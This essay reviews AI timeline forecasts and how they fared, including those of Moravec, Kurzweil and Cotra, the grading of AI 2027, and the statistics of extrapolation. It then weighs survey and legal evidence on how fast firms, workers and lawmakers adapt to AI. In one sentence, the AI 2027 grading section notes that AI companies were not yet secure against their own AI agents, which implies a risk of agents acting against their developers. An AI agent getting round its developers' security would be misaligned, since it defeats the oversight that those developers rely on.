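The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 operations per second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. The best supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few times 10^12 operations per second.

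In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extended past trends and correctly predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to do this in the 2020s. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale for $1,999 in January 2025, does about 1.05 × 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. These operations aren't quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, but the match is very good for a forecast made 27 years earlier.

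Moravec's predictions of AI ability were less accurate. In 1988 he had used the same method to forecast human-level AI by 2010. According to the article *Hans Moravec* on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, he got the processing power almost exactly right, but nothing in 2010 resembled human-level AI. He later gave separate dates for hardware and ability. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with the same 10^14 instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after the hardware became cheap.

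Moravec's forecast failed in 2010 partly because he estimated the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. A machine doing 10^14 operations a second would need about 6,700 years to perform the training compute of GPT-4. His figure looks much better as an estimate of the computation needed to run a trained model. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra estimates that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second, less than half of what Moravec thought a brain needed.

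### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec extended existing trends, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to rise. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which he expanded into a book in 2005, he argued that each generation of technology helps people build the next one sooner. He concluded that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

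His main evidence was the price of computation. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was now doubling every year. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004) lists the dates he derived:

| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
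| --- | --- | --- |
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| The whole human race | 2049 | 2059 |

A fall in price from $1,000 to one cent is a 100,000-fold fall. Kurzweil forecast that the first such fall would take 14 years, which requires the price to fall by a factor of 2.3 each year, and that the second would take ten years, which requires a factor of 3.2. At the recent rate for AI chips, a factor of 1.49 each year, a fall of this size would take 29 years.

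Kurzweil's first date has passed, and his forecast was off by a factor of about 400. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 calculations a second at the list price of NVIDIA's best gaming card. Using lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the computing power that $1,000 buys grows 1.49× a year, it would reach his target about 15 years late.

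Much of the error comes from his estimate of the brain, which was 200 times Moravec's, but the growth rate was also too high. Moravec mentions a new Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and did over 500 million instructions a second, or about 3 × 10^8 per $1,000. From that laptop in 1999 to the graphics card of 2025, speed per dollar rose about 170,000-fold, or 1.6× a year. Doubling every year would have raised it about 67-million-fold. Even the 170,000-fold figure overstates the growth, because a graphics card is specialised for arithmetic and isn't a complete computer.

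Kurzweil's date for AI matching human ability may turn out better. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly said AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. The 2029 date once seemed outrageous to many readers. It now falls between the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast for AI researchers and Erdil's later median for full automation.

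If Kurzweil's 2029 date for AI proves correct, that would be weak evidence for the price curve he derived it from. That curve tracked how much computing $1,000 would buy, whereas companies reached today's abilities by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

### How Cotra's dates moved

Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's biological anchors forecast repeated Moravec's 1988 method, which was to estimate how much computation the brain does and predict when computers would match it. Cotra's version was more careful because it estimated the computation needed for training separately, but it still required a guess about how much training was enough.

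In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. By August 2022 it was about 2040. She had come to think that AI could be transformative once it automated AI research, which is a lower bar than doing every kind of work. She also gave more weight to models trained on short tasks, which need much less compute, and had seen deep learning keep improving with scale. New measurements of hardware accounted for little of the change. In November 2023 she gave a median of about 13 years, or around 2036, for AI that could do 99% of existing remote jobs. Her expectations kept moving earlier, although this last date isn't strictly comparable because it is for a different milestone.

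A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because she should already have made any change she can predict. Several revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggest that the original date was too late or that each revision was too small, though three dates from one person are too few to establish this.

Cotra has since made forecasts that can fail within a year. In January 2026 she chose ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and five with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence scored them in August:

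| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story: close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
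| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had probably managed three, with two more in doubt. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, mostly because of mathematics. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software verified. She wasn't sure, though, that the agents could write the papers.

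She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for much larger changes, such as AI replacing a company's researchers. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Her caution seems the right response to a good score in mathematics and a poor one in wedding planning.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the next few years month by month in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and describes the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Events could therefore lag somewhat behind the scenario without showing that the group's forecasts were wrong.

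Their main score is the pace of progress. A score of 100% means that a quantity has moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65%. The predictions they checked then included these:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
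| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall score depends on how one averages the predictions. The 15 individual predictions had a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which lowered the score.

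The lowest score, 17%, was for the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, it was so low mainly because the graders had revised the starting point. Suppose the scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.3× to 1.5× in a year, but researchers later decide that it began at 1.1×. If it then rises to 1.3×, it has gained the predicted 0.2 but only reached the scenario's starting value, so its measured pace is zero.

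By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, or about 75% overall. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if that pace continued, or in early 2028 at 60%. Revenue was among the quantities ahead of the scenario. The biggest error was in how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although the graders thought people were clearly paying more attention than a year before.

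The predictions about China were partly accurate. The scenario predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the American leader in mid-2026, and the graders found a gap of about seven months. It also predicted that the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects by then, but the graders saw no sign of this. They also doubted that American companies had become as secure as the scenario described, because Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against their own AI agents.

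The people who made these predictions also graded them. They published their calculations and reported embarrassing results, including an error in a graph that had made their coding forecast look faster than their model implied. In 2025, time horizons grew at 104% of the pace on the corrected curve and 66% of the pace on the published one.

In November the weakest category became the strongest. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the 1.7× acceleration they inferred from METR's report was five months ahead of the scenario. Few of the August grades gave any sign of this, so the average pace across many quantities can be a poor guide to the pace of the one that matters most for the forecast.

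### Which way forecasters moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates became later during 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. In 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August, before the sharper change in November.

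In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 after seeing data from new models and METR's revised tasks. He also made a judgement call, lowering the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, the second change alone brings his forecast date forward by more than six months.

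In August, Lifland was glad he had kept his median forecast for a superhuman coder at 2030 instead of adopting the December 2028 date from the group's old model. Three months later, he expected a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

Most of the prominent revisions in 2026 moved forecasts earlier, including Patel's and, more modestly, Erdil's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people reconsidering their dates in response to METR's report on Anthropic. One was Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

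This agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it must be high, because many of the forecasters revised their dates within days of reading the same report. If METR's estimate is wrong, most of the November revisions are wrong too.

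Experts in other fields have collectively made the same mistake for long periods. Forecasters underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by roughly a factor of three for several decades, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). The paper lists shared information, herding and vested interests among the possible causes of such bias.

### What other technologies show about extrapolation

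Showing how reliable extrapolation usually is takes more than a few famous forecasts. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested extrapolation on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. Their method, which they call hindcasting, was to fit several formulas to the data from before each year in a record and compare the predictions with the later costs.

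The two most successful formulas were Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows, and a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law did slightly better. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws performed similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20% and production grows 40% a year. Wright's law then gives a 10% fall in cost each year, which is also what someone using Moore's law would measure. If production growth slows to 20%, Wright's law predicts a fall of only 6% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. The later paper *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law makes a large error, the other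 usually makes a similar one in the same direction. Agreement between the two laws is therefore weak evidence that their forecasts are right.

Errors grew steadily the further ahead the forecasts went. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of more than a factor of five.

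Farmer and Lafond explain how errors build up by treating a trend as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year moves the whole future path instead of fading away. A forecaster who estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should expect this squared error, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks:

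(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from a small error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The factor in front is there because the forecaster must also estimate the size of the shocks.

For a forecast ten years ahead from six past changes:

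5/3 × (10 + 100/6) = 44.4

With 40 past changes:

39/37 × (10 + 100/40) = 13.2

The short record gives a squared error 3.4 times as large. Expressing this as a range requires the size of the shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. They put the typical yearly shock at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in natural logarithms. For chip performance per dollar, growing 1.49× a year, that gives 0.32. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast would be too high or too low.

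| Years ahead | Six past changes | 40 past changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| 5 | 3.5× | 2.2× |
| 10 | 8.4× | 3.2× |
| 20 | 47× | 6.0× |

At a growth rate of 1.49× a year, performance per dollar rises about 54-fold in ten years. The typical range around that figure is 6× to 450× for a forecast based on the short record of six changes, and 17× to 170× for one based on the long record of 40. Measured in time, the typical error is about five years with the short record and three with the long one.

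Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew as the hindcasts reached further ahead, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out more slowly than the simple model assumes. Doubling the squared error raises the ten-year factors in the table from 8.4× to about 20× and from 3.2× to about 5×.

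Even these results may be too favourable. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs showed no clear improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to remove. At long horizons, the remaining technologies still improved slightly more slowly than predicted.

Collecting data more often doesn't make up for a short record. Quarterly figures over six years give 24 changes instead of six, but the forecast also covers four times as many steps, so the average growth rate is just as uncertain. That uncertainty becomes the larger of the two sources of error once the forecast period is longer than the record. The 5× trend in the training compute of language models began in 2020, so this happens for forecasts beyond about 2032. METR's faster trend in time horizons began in 2024, so the date for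 that trend is about 2029.

Applying the formula to these two trends is questionable, because Farmer and Lafond tested it on costs. Training compute depends heavily on a few companies' budgets, and time horizons depend on which tasks METR chooses. The formula also doesn't account for the mistake that made Moravec's 1988 forecast wrong, since a forecaster can know how much computing power will be available without knowing how much human-level AI needs.

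## What the evidence says about the speed of adaptation

The claim that society can't keep up with AI is about dates and rates, so it should be possible to check. By late 2026 the evidence included companies' user counts, official surveys of firms, payroll records and the dates laws took effect. These cover people's use of AI, its adoption by organisations (firms paying for it or building it into their work) and social adaptation, for which there is far less data.

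### People who use AI

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for all the company's products in September 2026. Growth therefore slowed from about 3× a year to at most 1.5× in the latest year. CTV News reports that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had expected, partly because of competition. Some of the slowdown thus reflects people choosing other companies' products.

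Generative AI has still spread faster than earlier technologies. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18–64 had used it. The Harvard Gazette (2024) compares this with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three. The difference is much smaller at work, where NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* puts AI at 28% of workers after two years and personal computers at 25% after three. Most people also needed no new equipment to use a chatbot, because they already had a phone and an internet connection. AI has spread less in places where fewer people have these. Bengio and colleagues think that under 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

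Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62% of Americans used generative AI in May 2026. Only a quarter of those users, or about 16% of the population, used it every day.

### Firms that use AI

The best measure for American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million employers of every size outside farming and asks each to respond once every 12 weeks (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). About 117,000 businesses responded during the winter of 2025–26, when the survey included extra questions on AI. The response rate was only around 10%, so the results could still be biased if firms that use AI are more or less willing to answer than other firms.

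In September 2023, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 about 10% did, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. The figure then jumped to about 18% because the U.S. Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys, Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The next comparison may be harder because an executive order has since made the Bureau ask firms about "Super Intelligence" instead.

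New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, which is easiest to track using the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the old measure of adoption by firms grew 68% in the year to September 2025. If it ended at about 10%, the odds multiplied by about 1.8 that year. On the new question, they have multiplied by about 1.7 a year. Adoption by firms has therefore kept a fairly steady pace, while METR's time horizons have multiplied by about 10 a year.

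At the recent pace, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2028, about five years after the share passed 5%. Electric motors took some 20 years to go from under 5% of factory power to half. This comparison exaggerates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user if someone in sales uses AI to draft an advertisement, whereas the figures for motors measured the share of factory power they supplied.

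Firms have predicted their own adoption quite well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use in June was in line with this. Over 20% later expected to use it in the first half of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports slightly lower use, at 17–20% between December and early May.

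Other surveys give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with those from the consultancy McKinsey and the business payments company Ramp.

| Source | Who it covers | What counts | Share |
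| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census, October 2026 | US employers outside farming | Use in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census, winter 2025–26 | The same, weighted by number of employees | The same | 32% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's American customers | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Executives in four countries | The firm uses some kind of AI | 69% |
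| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but its figure comes from Ramp's customers, who are unlikely to be typical.

According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds say that it only helps people with their tasks and hasn't replaced or created any. Over two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI themselves, but average use is 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week.

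### Effects on jobs and productivity

About nine in ten of those executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In the Census Bureau's much larger survey of winter 2025–26, most firms (95.7%) also reported that AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

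Executives may not notice small effects, but payroll records should show them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how the earnings of users and similar non-users changed after ChatGPT's launch. The average difference was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%, even though many users reported saving time. Of those users, 85% had spent the time saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking AI output, and these were about twice as common where the employer had an AI initiative.

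The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents could do much office work. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll data up to June 2026, found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22–25 has fallen about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and it comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

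It is unclear how much of this AI caused. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but firms that had adopted chatbots cut back no more than firms that hadn't. This is good evidence against a direct effect up to 2024, but the comparison would miss employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. The American gap has also widened since then.

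The evidence on national productivity is weaker still. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. Brynjolfsson thinks that firms' earlier investments in AI are starting to pay off. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. That extra 1.3 percentage points in one year is more than half of what American executives expect from AI over three years (2.25%), and most firms report no effect yet. AI can therefore explain only part of the increase unless the executives are badly mistaken. His lab's *AI Economic Indicators* tracks 12 signs of much faster economic growth and finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

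### The EU AI Act against the growth of compute

The European Union's AI Act is the easiest law to time because every stage has a date. The European Commission proposed it on April 21, 2021. The last column shows how much training compute grows between the proposal and each stage, at 5× a year. Two of the dates are still to come.

| Stage | Date | Months since proposal | Growth in training compute |
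| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry into force | August 1, 2024 | 39 | 200× |
| Bans on certain practices apply | February 2, 2025 | 45 | 440× |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2, 2025 | 51 | 1,000× |
| Original date for most high-risk duties | August 2, 2026 | 63 | 4,900× |
| New date for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | 79 | 42,000× |
| New date for high-risk systems inside products | August 2, 2028 | 87 | 120,000× |

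These multiples show how much the technology's main input can change while lawmakers and companies prepare. Any law that took 39 months would have the same multiple of 200, so the figure doesn't measure how out of date the Act was when it took effect.

The growth of compute hardly matters for many of the systems that the Act covers. The Act's high-risk duties apply to AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains. Much of the software that makes decisions about people in these areas still uses simple statistical methods, and if a program wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person needs the same protection regardless of the size of the largest training run.

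A better sign of lag is that the EU's proposed AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT launched 19 months after the proposal. Lawmakers added rules for these models during the negotiations, and the rules began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's launch.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a developer could match the performance of a model at that threshold with about 10^24 FLOP two years later and avoid the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model itself, but it has to keep doing so as software improves. A threshold based on a model's loss instead of its training compute would not need this particular correction.

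European institutions took 39 months to agree on the rules but only eight to postpone them. The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have applied. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the amendments address "acknowledged implementation challenges". The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months, during which compute would grow another 8.5× at the trend rate.

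### Institutions that responded within months

Institutions that can act without a legislature have moved faster. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. The response was fast, but one month isn't enough to tell whether it was effective, since submissions might have risen further without the cap.

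Students have reacted too. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026 and by 18% over two years, Business Standard reported from National Student Clearinghouse data. That implies a fall of about 7% the previous year. Journalists blame AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. If they are right, hundreds of thousands of families changed their plans faster than most governments changed a rule. It is too early to tell whether they chose well, because a student who picked a different subject in 2026 will graduate in about 2030, into a job market that nobody can forecast with much confidence. Their choices may turn out to resemble the late corrections of Sandberg's helmsman.

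Mathematicians changed their habits even faster. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Part of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit it, though that would also be a change in professional norms.

### Measuring the lag directly

Ideally, researchers would record when a dangerous capability first appeared, when anyone could obtain it, when it first did serious harm and when a safeguard started working. The time between the first two dates has been measured. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model had the cyber abilities that leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A company can restrict access to a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. There seems to be no comparable series for safeguards,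 so evidence of how long they take to start working has to come from individual cases.

DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared in June 2019, and the harm began almost at once. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, seven and a half years after the app appeared. That gap is only a rough guide to how long people went without protection, because some countries and online platforms acted sooner and the ban won't stop every such system.

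Fake images in general are another example. Epoch AI found that American adults could identify pictures from early Midjourney models 71% of the time, but only 54% of the time for image models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. People's own judgement had been a partial safeguard, but it now offers little protection. The EU will instead require providers to mark AI-generated content, though lawmakers postponed this duty to December 2, 2026, according to the law firm VdA. It therefore takes effect up to two years after the newer models were released.

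The results on cyberattacks so far are reassuring but cover very little time. Epoch AI polled American adults in June 2026, around the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and again in September, and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The poll would miss most attacks on companies. If open-weight models take six or seven months to catch up with Fable 5, attackers would not have unrestricted access to similar abilities until around the end of the year, after both polls.

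### Which view the evidence supports

The measurements of jobs and productivity fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations determine how quickly AI changes work. Over a billion people use AI, yet most firms use it narrowly and report no effect, and Danish workers reorganised their tasks without any visible change in average pay. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI are the main possible exception. But these results come from models that could do much less than today's. When the Danish study ended, leading models' time horizons were still under an hour, and METR now measures time horizons of up to 27 hours. The null results are strong evidence that chatbots alone didn't transform work in two years, but much weaker evidence about the effects of agents.

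The pacing problem looks real in law. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will take effect at least six and a half years after the Act was first proposed, and the latest change lengthened the wait. One law isn't enough to show that legislatures are getting slower, though, and the Act's early stages reached general-purpose models in under three years. The evidence counts most strongly against the view that slow adoption will protect people from misuse, because fake nudes spread without any firm having to reorganise.

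There are some signs that AI could also speed up adaptation. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation by the end of 2024, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give people access to expertise they would otherwise lack, but ambitious people may simply be more likely both to try a chatbot and to change jobs. Inside OpenAI, where researchers have the best tools and few old systems to work around, Epoch AI estimates that the value of their coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month.

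If AI were already helping ordinary firms adopt it, adoption should be speeding up. The Census figures don't show this yet, since the odds of a firm using AI have grown no faster since November 2025 than in the year before. The comparison is rough because the Census question changed, and it doesn't measure whether firms already using AI are doing more with it.

Legislatures may gain less from AI, because much of a law's timetable consists of negotiation and consultation. If drafting and analysis had taken up 10 of the AI Act's 39 months, and AI could have done all of it instantly, the Act would still have taken 29 months. Growing at 5× a year, training compute would have increased about 49-fold in that time, instead of 200-fold over the full 39 months. At arXiv, AI has so far added to moderators' work by helping authors write papers faster than moderators can check them.
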